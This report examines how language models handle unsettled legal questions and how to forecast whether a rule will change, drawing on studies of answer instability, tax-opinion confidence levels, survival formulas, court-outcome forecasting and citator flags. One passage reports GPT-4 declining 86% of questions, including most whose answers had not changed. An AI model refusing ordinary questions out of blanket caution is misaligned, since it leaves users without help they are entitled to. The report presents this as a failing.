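In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues gave fifteen models 138 insurance disputes and phrased each question in nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?". The verdict changed with the phrasing in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Even GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was consistent on only five disputes. With the plainest wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority view of ordinary readers 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". All these models are several generations old. A user who asks only once may get a confident verdict with no sign that another phrasing would have reversed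 it.

### Whether a changing answer reveals an open question

If models give inconsistent answers to open questions, the inconsistency might warn users that the law is unsettled. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented and had a model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked each of three models every question 20 times in identical words, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

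Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of these answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same interests, much as the judges had. In one case, the issue was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each model sometimes answered that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

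That suggests the models waver because the law is unsettled, but the other results suggest the cause lies in the models. Every question in the set had divided a court, so if wavering were a reliable sign of unsettled law, each model should have wavered on nearly all of them. Claude wavered on 53 of 500. If the questions were the cause, all three models should also have wavered on the same ones, but they did so on only 24, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Because the set contained no easy questions, it can't show how often a model wavers on settled law.

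Newer models change their answers less often, which makes inconsistency an even weaker sign of unsettled law. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on fifteen split decisions from the United States, England and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal question, the large commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. An assistant that treated this consistency as evidence of settled law would have been wrong in all fifteen cases. When the researchers added arguments for both parties and then swapped the order of the arguments, the same group of models changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials. One small model did so in 58%.

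The linguistic study *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) offers the explanation that repeated runs show noise around one model's fixed judgment, whereas people in a group hold different judgments. Models aren't always this consistent, though. On ambiguous shop policies in *DRIP-R* (2026), two runs of the same model agreed only 44.7% of the time on average.

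Comparing different models works better, at least outside law. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had thirteen models and three trained people classify political texts under the same written instructions. They measured disagreement among the models as the chance that two models drawn at random differ, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer yes. It was about 0.08 when the people agreed and about 0.25 when they split. For one task, the researchers also rewrote the instructions to be clearer. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most recent models improved too, so at least part of the disagreement had come from the instructions.

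Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models scored company calls. Observable features of the firms and texts explained only 20% of the variation in disagreement, and much of the rest seemed peculiar to individual models. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) compared older models' uncertainty with the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights and found a poor match.

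Dong and colleagues found that an assistant can judge a rule's ambiguity better by applying the rule to concrete cases, as readers with many points of view would, than by asking itself whether the rule is ambiguous. Each reader judges whether the rule permits a case, and the disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average answer from 0 to 1. If 27 of 30 readers say yes, the score is 0.36; if they split evenly, it is 1. The rule's score is the average over all cases. When a language model played the readers, the scores for 20 university speech policies had a correlation of 0.48 with those from real people. A model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse. On a set of policies built to mislead, direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order.

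A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, and it comes from one subject. An assistant has reason to look for conflicting authorities when capable models disagree, but their agreement doesn't prove that the law is settled. Conflicting decisions or provisions are far better evidence that a question is unsettled, and a user can check them.

### How lawyers grade and disclose doubt

US tax lawyers have long stated in written opinions how likely a court would be to uphold a client's position. They express this likelihood in words and attach rough percentages to each level of confidence. A strong enough position can spare the client a penalty, usually 20% of the underpaid tax.

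| Opinion level | Usual understanding of the chance of success | In the Treasury regulations |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | 90–95% or more | Not defined |
| "Should" | 70–75% or more | Not defined |
| "More likely than not" | Above 50% | Defined as above 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | About 40% | Defined in words |
| "Reasonable basis" | About 20% | Defined in words |

Under Treasury Regulation section 1.6662-4, a tax position has substantial authority only if the authorities supporting it are substantial when weighed against the opposing ones. The chance that nobody will audit the return doesn't count. More than one position on the same item can have substantial authority, which amounts to official recognition that the law can be unsettled. The authority must exist either when the taxpayer files the return or on the last day of the tax year, so a later ruling the other way doesn't remove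 the protection.

These percentages are hard to check, because few of the positions reach a court. They also combine uncertainty in the law itself with the lawyer's doubt about having read it correctly. Opinion letters usually address later changes in the law in a separate sentence.

Courts disagree about whether a lawyer must tell the client that a point of law is unsettled. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award against a lawyer who had not properly researched whether a divorcing husband's retirement benefits belonged to both spouses. The court held that unsettled law doesn't excuse a failure to research it. But in *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), a California appeal court protected from liability a lawyer who had studied a similar question and reached a reasoned view that later proved wrong. It declined to impose a further duty to tell the client about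 the uncertainty.

Massachusetts and Nebraska require lawyers to tell clients when an important legal question is unsettled. In *Williams v. Ely* (1996), lawyers had advised clients that they could give up interests in a family trust without owing gift tax, but the US Supreme Court later took the opposite view in another case. The Massachusetts court held the lawyers liable because they had presented an open question as settled, which deprived the clients of the chance to weigh the risk. In *Wood v. McGrath, North, Mullin & Kratz* (1999), the Nebraska Supreme Court held that the protection for lawyers' reasonable judgments does not cover a failure to tell a client about unsettled issues that matter to a settlement. The English Court of Appeal similarly held in *Barker v Baxendale Walker* (2017) that a tax adviser should have warned of a significant risk that the arrangement would fail.

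None of these duties binds a chatbot's developer, but they show that reasonable advice on an open question can still mislead a client who takes it for settled law.

### The view that a right answer exists

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that law contains principles as well as rules, so it still supplies an answer when a rule's language doesn't settle a case. Hart had argued that judges in such cases have discretion and make new law. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The judges relied on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong, which Dworkin considered already part of the law. He thought the right answer in a case is the one that best fits and justifies the legal system's past decisions. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*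 (2025) counts his argument among the most influential replies to strong claims of indeterminacy.

Disagreement among judges doesn't refute Dworkin, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer. An objection that is harder to answer is that justifying past decisions requires a theory of justice, and people don't share one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* concludes that Dworkin's instruction to judges is empty without some agreement on what justice means. Other scholars, cited in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, hold that legal indeterminacy is real but moderate.

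If Dworkin is right, doubt about the trampoline is a lack of knowledge that better reasoning could in principle reduce. An assistant should then set out the competing readings, argue for the best one, and say how likely it is to be correct, as a tax opinion does. It should still tell the user that no court has decided the point, because that is true whether or not Dworkin is right, and the user can verify it.

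A probability assigned to an answer to an open legal question would be very hard to test. Calibration scores require known answers, and an open question has none until a court rules. Even a ruling may not provide the correct answer if, as Dworkin held, judges can get the law wrong.

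## Estimating how likely a rule is to change

A forecast that a rule will change within a year is easier to check than an answer to an open legal question, because after a year the rule either has changed or hasn't. Estimating the survival probability *S(h)* is therefore ordinary forecasting, and much of the evidence is public.

### Scheduled, pending and unannounced changes

How well anyone can foresee a change depends on how far lawmakers or courts have got with it.

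| Kind of change | Examples | Where an assistant can look |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Amounts that rise with inflation every January, expiry dates, enacted amendments not yet in force | The rule's own text, the official gazette |
| Pending | Bills, proposed regulations, appeals | Parliamentary records, agencies' notices of proposed rules, court dockets |
| Unannounced | A bill that nobody has introduced, a ruling in a case that nobody has filed | Past changes to this rule and similar ones |

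The same change can belong in each of the three rows at different times. The end of the signature requirement for German tenants was still unannounced in 2020, was pending in early October 2024 and became scheduled on 29 October.

A scheduled change isn't always fully known. A taxpayer may know that a threshold will rise on 1 January but not by how much. Lawmakers also sometimes extend a rule that is about to expire. If they have extended it before, its expiry is better treated as a pending change that may not happen.

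*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) sorts other kinds of fact in much the same way. It separates answers that are expected to change, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics, from those that change occasionally, such as the name of the Attorney General, and those that change less predictably, such as which African economy is the largest.

### A constant yearly rate

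For unannounced changes, the simplest estimate assumes that a rule faces the same risk every year. Suppose lawmakers change rules of a certain kind at a rate *r* of 0.05 a year, or once in twenty years on average. Divide each year into *n* short periods, each with a chance *r*/*n* of change. A rule survives *h* years only if it survives all *n* × *h* periods, and the probability of that is (1 − *r*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* × *h* times. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches:

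***S(h)* = exp(−*r* × *h*)**

With *r* = 0.05, the survival probability is 0.951 over one year, 0.78 over five years and 0.61 over ten.

The rate comes from counting past changes. If twenty similar sections of a code changed a total of fifteen times in fifteen years, the rate is fifteen changes divided by 300 section-years, or 0.05 changes per section per year. A single rule's own history is a weaker basis, because a section that has never changed gets a rate of zero, which predicts that it never will. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on facts such as who coaches a team or heads a government. The formula was moderately good at identifying facts that had changed since a model's training if they had also changed before, but it did no better than chance on facts with no earlier change.

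Pooling similar rules avoids estimating a zero rate of change for a rule that has not yet changed. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes a system that learns a separate "shelf life" for each kind of medical fact from how often new records replace old ones. The learned shelf life is 4 days for a blood pressure reading, 98 days for a treatment and 3,847 days for a genetic mutation. A legal version might keep separate rates for tax thresholds, filing formalities and definitions.

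The count should include only changes of substance, which automated monitoring can easily get wrong. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated how quickly the web pages behind stored answers change, counting any alteration to a page's main text. The half-life, the time by which half of the items have changed, was 16 days for corporate and policy facts and only 22 days for historical and definitional facts, even though the latter hardly ever change. A language model reviewed 396 such alterations and judged that only 34.3% affected whether the answer was correct. Monitoring a ministry's web page this way would greatly overestimate how often the rule changes.

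The formula also shows the value of checking again, because the time is counted from the latest check. In *ChurnBench* (2026), Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick simulated a company whose licences, prices and staff kept changing, and put 180 questions to an assistant that worked from stored copies of the data. After 28 days, 4 answers were outdated with scheduled updates, compared with 45 without updates. They found that exposure to outdated data depends on the rate of change multiplied by the time between updates, which corresponds to *r* × *h*.

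A rule's risk of changing varies over time. For landmark US laws, the chance of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*. A single rate fitted to all such laws would be too low for an eight-year-old law and too high for a forty-year-old one. An assistant could use a different rate for each age band, or a full probability curve. *Chronocept* (2025) uses such curves to model how long a piece of information stays valid, with a centre, width and skew that vary from item to item.

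### Adding pending changes

When someone has already proposed a change, the background rate alone is not enough. The second estimator multiplies together the probabilities that each pending change will fail, then multiplies the result by the background survival probability.

Suppose a business wants to rely on a rule for one year. A bill to repeal the rule has a 15% chance of succeeding in that time, a court challenge has a 30% chance, and the background rate is 0.05.

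1. The bill fails with probability 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.
2. The court challenge fails with probability 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.
3. No unannounced change occurs with probability exp(−0.05) = 0.951.
4. The rule survives the year with probability 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.951 = 0.57.

The volatility over the year is therefore 43%, although each separate threat is more likely to fail than to succeed.

The 15% has to be the chance that the bill passes, changes the rule in substance and takes effect within the year. If the year ends in December, a bill that passes in November but takes effect the following July doesn't count. The background rate should cover only changes that nobody has yet announced. A rate taken from a rule's whole history includes changes that began as bills or lawsuits, so using it would count part of the risk twice.

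### Changes that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the threats are independent, meaning that news about the bill would not change the estimate for the court challenge. An election can link the two, because if the opposition wins, it may pass the bill and also stop defending the rule in court. The next table keeps the overall chances at 15% and 30% but makes both depend on an election that each side has a 50% chance of winning.

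| | Opposition wins | Government wins | Before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill succeeds | 28% | 2% | 15% |
| Court challenge succeeds | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Rule survives the year | 34% | 84% | 59% |

The shared cause raises the forecast only from 57% to 59%, because the bill is now more likely to pass in cases where the court would have struck down the rule anyway. However the bill and the challenge are linked, the probability that the rule survives stays between 52%, if they never both succeed, and 67%, if the challenge succeeds whenever the bill does. Treating the two as independent is therefore tolerable for this one rule. After the election, however, the right forecast is either 34% or 84%, so a business that keeps using 57% will be either 23 points too high or 27 points too low.

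Treating repeals as independent can produce a much larger error for someone who depends on many rules. If ten rules each have an independent 10% chance of repeal, there is about a 35% chance that all ten survive. Now suppose that repeal is possible only if one party wins, that the party has a 20% chance of winning, and that if it wins, each rule has an independent 50% chance of repeal. Each rule still has a 10% chance of repeal overall, but the chance that all ten survive is about 80%.

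Repeals tend to happen in clusters. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied major repeals by the US Congress over more than 130 years and found spikes when the majority party was united and had recently regained control after a long time in the minority. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa gives the example of the Republicans, who won both chambers in 1994 and over the next three Congresses repealed the Glass-Steagall banking law, the main federal programme of cash aid for poor families, and the national speed limit. One-party control of government was only a weak predictor of repeals by itself.

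Courts go through such periods too. Keckler (2005), in *The Hazards of Precedent*, applied survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live, to about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court. Between about 1950 and 1964, precedents faced an unusually high risk even after he allowed for their individual characteristics. He links this to judges taking more responsibility for correcting earlier judges' rules instead of leaving that to the legislature.

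### Measured rates of legal change

Researchers have counted overruled precedents more thoroughly than amended statutes. The US Supreme Court overturned an earlier decision in 236 of its 29,202 rulings from 1789 through the term that began in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* In the last twenty of those terms, it did so in 21 of 1,471 rulings, or 1.4%.

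The share of new rulings that overturn an old one is easy to mistake for the chance that a particular precedent will be overturned, which is what a person relying on that precedent needs to know. Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) reports an average of 1.6 overturned precedents per term since 2005. With roughly 29,000 past rulings, that is a chance of about one in 18,000 per ruling each year. The rate for precedents that still matter must be higher, since many old rulings concern disputes that no longer arise.

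Averages over all precedents also become nearly useless once a specific challenge is under way. Pew Research Center reported in spring 2026 that the Court was considering whether to overrule two precedents, one on the president's power over federal agencies and the other on campaign spending by political parties. By July it had overruled both. The agency precedent dated from 1935, so an estimate based on its age would have made it look very safe, even though the Court's docket showed that it was in danger.

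Pew Research Center also found that overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and that 57% had stood for less than 25 years. More than 99% of rulings have never been overturned, so these figures don't show how long a typical precedent lasts.

How likely a rule is to change depends partly on its subject. Criminal procedure accounts for 11% of all the Court's cases but 27% of those that overturned a precedent. Keckler found that how long an Illinois precedent lasts is affected by whether it concerns criminal law and whether a judge dissented. An assistant could use such features to adjust the average.

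Counts of formal overrulings miss some changes in the law. In Illinois, 721 opinions had ceased to be good law by 2005, but later rulings had overturned only 413 of them. The US Supreme Court changed its test for racial gerrymandering in *Louisiana v. Callais* in 2026 but said it was only updating the framework from a 1986 case. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had transformed the framework. A citizen who relied on the old test would have lost as much as if the Court had openly overruled it.

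Statutes raise the same problem, because a legislature can severely weaken a law without repealing it. Ragusa describes how Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act after the 2016 election but cut the penalty for having no health insurance to $0. He and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills or entirely new laws. A low estimated chance of repeal is therefore little evidence that a law won't be amended.

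*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) argues that divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment affect how soon Congress changes a major law. Both conditions are known when a law passes, before it has any history of amendment.

The useful figure for estimating how likely a rule is to change is the yearly chance that a given section changes in substance. Dated histories of individual provisions, like those behind the Norwegian benchmark *norregel*, would let researchers calculate it for each kind of rule. Growth in the total amount of legal text is a poor substitute. German federal statutes contained about 55% more text in 2019 than in 1998, according to *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), and in the United States regulations drove most of the growth. But a legislature can add thousands of pages without touching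 the section a user relies on, or change one word in that section, as the Bundestag did for tenants.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

A model can also estimate how long a fact will stay true directly from the fact's wording. Zhang and Choi (2023) called this task fact duration prediction in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. They wanted to stop a system trained in 2018 from confidently giving outdated answers in 2021.

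1. The system answers a question and turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens".
2. A second, small language model predicts how long the statement stays true. One version predicts a single duration, and another gives a probability for each of thirteen durations. The researchers trained both on dated facts from Wikidata, a public database, and on news text.
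3. The system compares the prediction with the time since its training and lowers its confidence accordingly.

With the version that gives probabilities, the adjustment is:

**adjusted confidence = original confidence × probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training**

If the original confidence is 0.80 and the fact has a 60% chance of lasting the three years since training, the adjusted confidence is 0.48. The single-duration version is cruder because it leaves the confidence unchanged until the predicted duration has passed and then sets it to zero.

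The best version predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average. Zhang and Choi then tested the adjustment on 322 questions, nearly half of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. They used two question-answering systems: T5, which answers from what it learned in training, and DPR, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

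| | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by 2018 answers | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Correct by 2021 answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Calibration error in 2021, no adjustment | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| After lowering every confidence figure by the same amount | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| After adjusting by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |

Zhang and Choi summarise the reduction in calibration error as 50–60%. The main version reduced it by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, and a variant that used the average predicted duration reduced it by 59% for DPR. However, lowering every confidence score equally produced almost two-thirds of the improvement for T5 and almost nine-tenths for DPR. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising that the systems were out of date rather than from knowing which facts change quickly. The predicted durations helped DPR more on another measure. Among answers above a confidence cut-off chosen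 to give 55% accuracy in 2018, 43.5% were correct in 2021 with the duration adjustment and 25.6% with the equal adjustment.

Zhang and Choi describe several ways the system fails. A fact that normally lasts a decade may change after a year, and the system will still assign high confidence to the old answer. It also doesn't account for when a fact began. It predicted that the answer to when a volcano last erupted in Iceland would last ten years, which was reasonable, but the answer as of 2018 was already eight years old and changed in 2021. It predicted that the number of episodes of a television series would change within a year, although the series had ended. Typical durations can also change, as with the world's tallest building, which loses its title more often as technology advances.

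They also tried GPT-4, which declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed. It gave no estimate of how often an answer was likely to change. Current assistants can search the web and have less reason to refuse, but the result shows that general caution about outdated information can make an assistant much less useful for stable facts.

For legal advice, the method looks in the wrong direction. It asks whether a fact has changed between training and the question, while the German tenant in November 2024 needed to know whether the rule would change between the question and the objection. The same predicted durations can answer that if the calculation includes the rule's present age, *a*:

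***S(h)* = probability of lasting at least *a* + *h* ÷ probability of lasting at least *a***

If 60% of similar rules last at least four years and 45% last at least six, a rule that is already four years old has a 75% chance (0.45 ÷ 0.60) of lasting at least two more.

The method also combines the risk of change with uncertainty about the answer in a single confidence score. As with the employer and the farmer, a reader who sees an adjusted confidence of 0.48 can't tell whether to doubt the answer or watch for a change in the rule.

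### What models encode about changeable facts

Models may already hold some information about which facts change. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on about 47,000 prompts covering fixed facts, such as a person's place of birth, and changeable ones, such as the team an athlete plays for. All six models gave changeable facts a lower probability. Llama-2's average was 0.28 for changeable facts and 0.55 for fixed facts that have one correct answer.

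Lower confidence on changeable facts doesn't prove that a model represents them as changeable, because the models were also less accurate on those facts. Fierro and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a statement. The probe distinguished changeable from fixed facts with 74% to 89% accuracy, even for kinds of fact absent from its training data. Most of the models were also more likely to switch to a new answer given in the prompt when the fact was changeable.

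Asking a model directly whether an answer is likely to change also works fairly well. Pletenev and colleagues had twelve models label questions from users of a chat assistant as stable or changeable. The best, a Llama 3.1 model, scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.637. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. A small classifier trained for the task scored higher than all of them, at 0.906. The models' uncertainty about an answer correlated only weakly with whether the answer was changeable, between 0.17 and 0.35.

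Elbadry and colleagues separated uncertainty from change more sharply. They wrote 3,511 questions about who leads governments, coaches teams, chairs organisations or owns companies, and trained probes on six models to detect whether an answer had changed since the model's training. They measured success by the chance that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

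The probe for change also relied on almost entirely different internal features from the probes for correctness and uncertainty. When the researchers removed the directions those two probes used, the change probe's score fell by at most 0.002. In these models, the signal that an answer may be wrong is therefore largely separate from the signal that a rule may have changed, and a single confidence figure captures only the signal that the answer may be wrong.

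The probe did more than learn how often each fact changes. On facts with earlier changes it scored 0.905, compared with 0.709 for the constant-rate formula, and it scored 0.777 on facts where the formula was no better than guessing. If an assistant could check only a fifth of its answers, using the probe to choose them would catch 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula. A model can't contain news from after its training, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as an official's long time in office. It worked better for facts that often appear with dates in training text, so it may work less well for obscure legal provisions, which probably don't.

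These experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading assistants have. Elbadry and colleagues list legislation as a subject for future work. A probe also requires access to a model's internals, which is available to developers but not to ordinary users.

### Forecasting bills and court rulings

The second estimator needs a probability for each pending change. A sensible starting point is the share of similar proposals that succeed. Only a few percent of bills introduced in the US Congress become law, while in a parliamentary system a majority government passes most of the bills it introduces. The forecaster can then adjust for the bill's sponsor, its stage and the time left in the session.

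AI systems have become good at such adjustments. The best now match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on a test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. ForecastBench covers many subjects, so the result doesn't show how accurate these systems are on bills in particular. But it suggests that a figure like the 15% in the worked example no longer has to come from a human expert.

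In *The Predictable Court* (2026), Stiglitz trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data. It correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes and 74% of individual votes in the term that began in October 2024. Best Practice AI reports that an older model correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes over nearly two centuries. These figures need a baseline because the side that appeals to the Supreme Court usually wins. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, puts that side's historical win rate at 66% or more, so a forecaster could look fairly skilled by always picking it.

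*Predicting the Court* makes a similar criticism after testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the following term. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from relying on the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analyzing the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow, technical grounds. Newer models may no longer make this error, but it matters when forecasting change because a narrow decision often leaves the existing rule in place.

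Predicting who wins a case is different from predicting whether a rule will change, because a party can win on the facts, on procedure or under existing precedent. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Supreme Court overrulings are difficult to predict, partly because the Court has never fully listed the factors it considers or explained how it weighs them. An assistant would be far too confident if it treated an 82% success rate at picking winners as its accuracy at predicting overrulings.

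### Scoring forecasts of change

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all forecasts:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²**

A score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the example with the bill and the court challenge, the forecast probability of change was 43%. If the rule changes, that forecast scores (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. If the rule survives, it scores 0.43² = 0.18. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) scored 0.186 on forecasts it made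 about 240 days ahead.

A low Brier score can be misleading when changes are rare. If 2% of rules change in a year, an assistant that gives every rule a 2% chance scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, even though it can't tell which rules are more likely to change. Evaluators should therefore compare an assistant's score with that of a forecaster who knows only the average rate. Mansoor and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.098 for their model of changing web pages. About 10.9% of their items had changed, so if the rate was the same in the test data, giving every item a 10.9% chance would have scored 0.097.

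One surprising repeal is only weak evidence about whether a forecast was good. If an assistant gives a rule a 5% chance of repeal and parliament repeals it, the forecast may still have been right, since one in twenty such rules should be repealed. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. The repeal is still some evidence against the 5% forecast, because a rival who said 20% gave four times as much probability to what happened. The rival therefore deserves somewhat more trust than before. If the rule had survived, the assistant would have gained very little on the rival, who also thought survival likely.

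A single correct prediction calls for the same caution. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a small experiment in June 2026 in which three legal AI platforms made the same prediction about *Chatrie v. United States*, a then pending case on police use of phone location data. The ruling could not show which platform forecasts best, because all three would be right or wrong together.

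A fair test of an assistant's forecasts needs many of them. If an assistant gives each of 100 independent rules a 5% chance of changing, anything from one to ten changes would be unremarkable, while fifteen would be strong evidence that 5% was too low. But if all 100 rules depend on the same parliament, one unexpected election might cause all fifteen changes, and the result would be closer to one observation than to a hundred. The test would have to cover several legislatures or several elections to distinguish inaccurate forecasts from chance.

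## Change warnings in legal research tools and official sources

Lawyers had warnings about unreliable law long before anyone tried to compute the probability that a law would change. A *citator* is a service that tracks how later cases and laws have affected a legal authority and marks that authority with symbols. Shepard's, now owned by LexisNexis, has covered US law since 1873. Its main rival is KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, and Bloomberg Law offers a third citator, BCite.

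A warning symbol can mean that the law has already changed, that someone is trying to change it, or that its current validity is in doubt. A lawyer would normally stop relying on an overruled point, monitor a pending bill, and read further when a law's current validity is in doubt.

### KeyCite's flags

The definitions below come from Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags* and, for the red-striped flag, Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law*.

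| Symbol | What it means | Type of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag on a case | At least one point of law in the case is no longer good | Past change |
| Red-striped flag on a case | A court has overruled part of the case, and the flag links to the relevant passage | Past change |
| Red flag on a statute | A recent law has amended, repealed or superseded it, or a court has held at least part of it invalid | Past change |
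| Yellow flag on a case | The case has some negative history, such as criticism, but no court has reversed or overruled it | Doubt about validity |
| Yellow flag on a statute | Several unrelated things, described below | Any of the three |
| Blue-striped flag on a case | A party has appealed to a federal court of appeals or the US Supreme Court | Pending change |
| Overruling Risk icon on a case | The case relies on another decision that a court has since overruled | Doubt about validity |
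| Blue H or green C | The case has some history, or other documents cite it | None |

The yellow flag on a statute is the least informative warning. It can appear because a new law has renumbered the section, a bill would amend it, a court has questioned its constitutionality, or courts criticised an earlier version. Renumbering doesn't affect the reader. A bill lowers the probability that the rule will survive, while a constitutional doubt lowers confidence in the rule as it stands. Thomson Reuters does avoid some irrelevant warnings by not flagging a statute when a bill merely mentions it.

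The same colour can indicate any of these causes, but the record behind it shows which one applies. A research guide from Vanderbilt University notes that Westlaw and Lexis may treat the same statute differently, but both give a reason, such as "repealed" or "proposed legislation". The checklist in the University of San Diego's *Citators for Statutes* contains three separate questions for students: whether they have the right version for their dates, whether legislation is pending, and whether a court has invalidated the section.

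In Canada, the yellow flag can also mean that a court has allowed an appeal to go ahead, or that editors have not yet analysed a newly added reference to the case, according to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*. A Canadian lawyer may therefore see the same flag for a pending change and for unfinished editorial work.

Red flags on statutes have a different gap, because under Thomson Reuters' definition a statute gets one when a recent law has amended it, whether or not the amendment has taken effect. For 64 days in late 2024, an amendment to the German tenant's rule had been enacted but was not yet in effect. A red flag would have correctly warned the tenant about the amendment, but a tenant who took it to mean "no longer good law" might have sent an invalid email in December, while the old rule still applied.

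The blue-striped flag, which marks a case under appeal, is KeyCite's closest equivalent to a pure change warning for cases. Thomson Reuters' *Why Westlaw Classic?* describes the flag as neutral. It links to the court's docket, doesn't appear in the tab that lists negative treatment, and disappears when the reviewing court decides. It doesn't cover appeals from a state trial court to that state's appeal court, or appeals that began in a federal agency. It also doesn't indicate how likely an appeal is to succeed.

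The Overruling Risk icon marks a doubt about current law, although its name sounds like a forecast. Suppose Case A relies on Case B for a point of law, and Case C then overrules Case B without mentioning Case A. Case A wouldn't get an ordinary flag, because nothing has happened to it directly, but it gets this icon because the point may not stand without Case B. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* adds that orange brackets mark the affected paragraphs, which helps because a long opinion may rely on Case B for only one of its points.

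Most cases have no flag. Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* tells students that such a case is generally "currently valid, but its status may change over time". Any case's status may change, so this warning doesn't help anyone decide which cases to watch. The same page recommends a more useful feature, an alert when a case's status changes. It suits someone like the employer in the earlier example, who was sure of the present rule but worried about a bill.

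### Shepard's signals and the "At Risk" alert

Shepard's uses more symbols, and nearly all of them mark something that has already happened. In LexisNexis' *Valuable tools help you reach a decision point quickly and easily*, a red signal means strong negative treatment, such as a later court overruling or reversing the case. A red exclamation point on a statute means that a court has held it unconstitutional or void. An orange signal means that a later court has questioned whether the case is still good law because of an intervening event, such as a new statute.

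A yellow signal means possible negative treatment, which includes criticism but also "distinguished by". A court distinguishes an earlier case when it finds that the facts differ or that the law applies differently to them. This often leaves the earlier rule unchanged, so many yellow signals mean only that the rule did not fit another case. Green signals mark positive treatment, and blue ones mark neutral analysis or plain citations.

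Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Using Shepard’s® Citation Service on Lexis* says that a statute may carry a separate notice that pending legislation would change it if passed, whereas KeyCite's yellow flag combines this warning with another. LexisNexis also forecasts whether bills will pass, but in a different product. LexisNexis' *Is Legislative Outlook displayed for all legislation* lists green for a high probability, yellow for medium and red for low. For a business that depends on the present rule, a green bill is therefore the most dangerous, the opposite of what green means in Shepard's.

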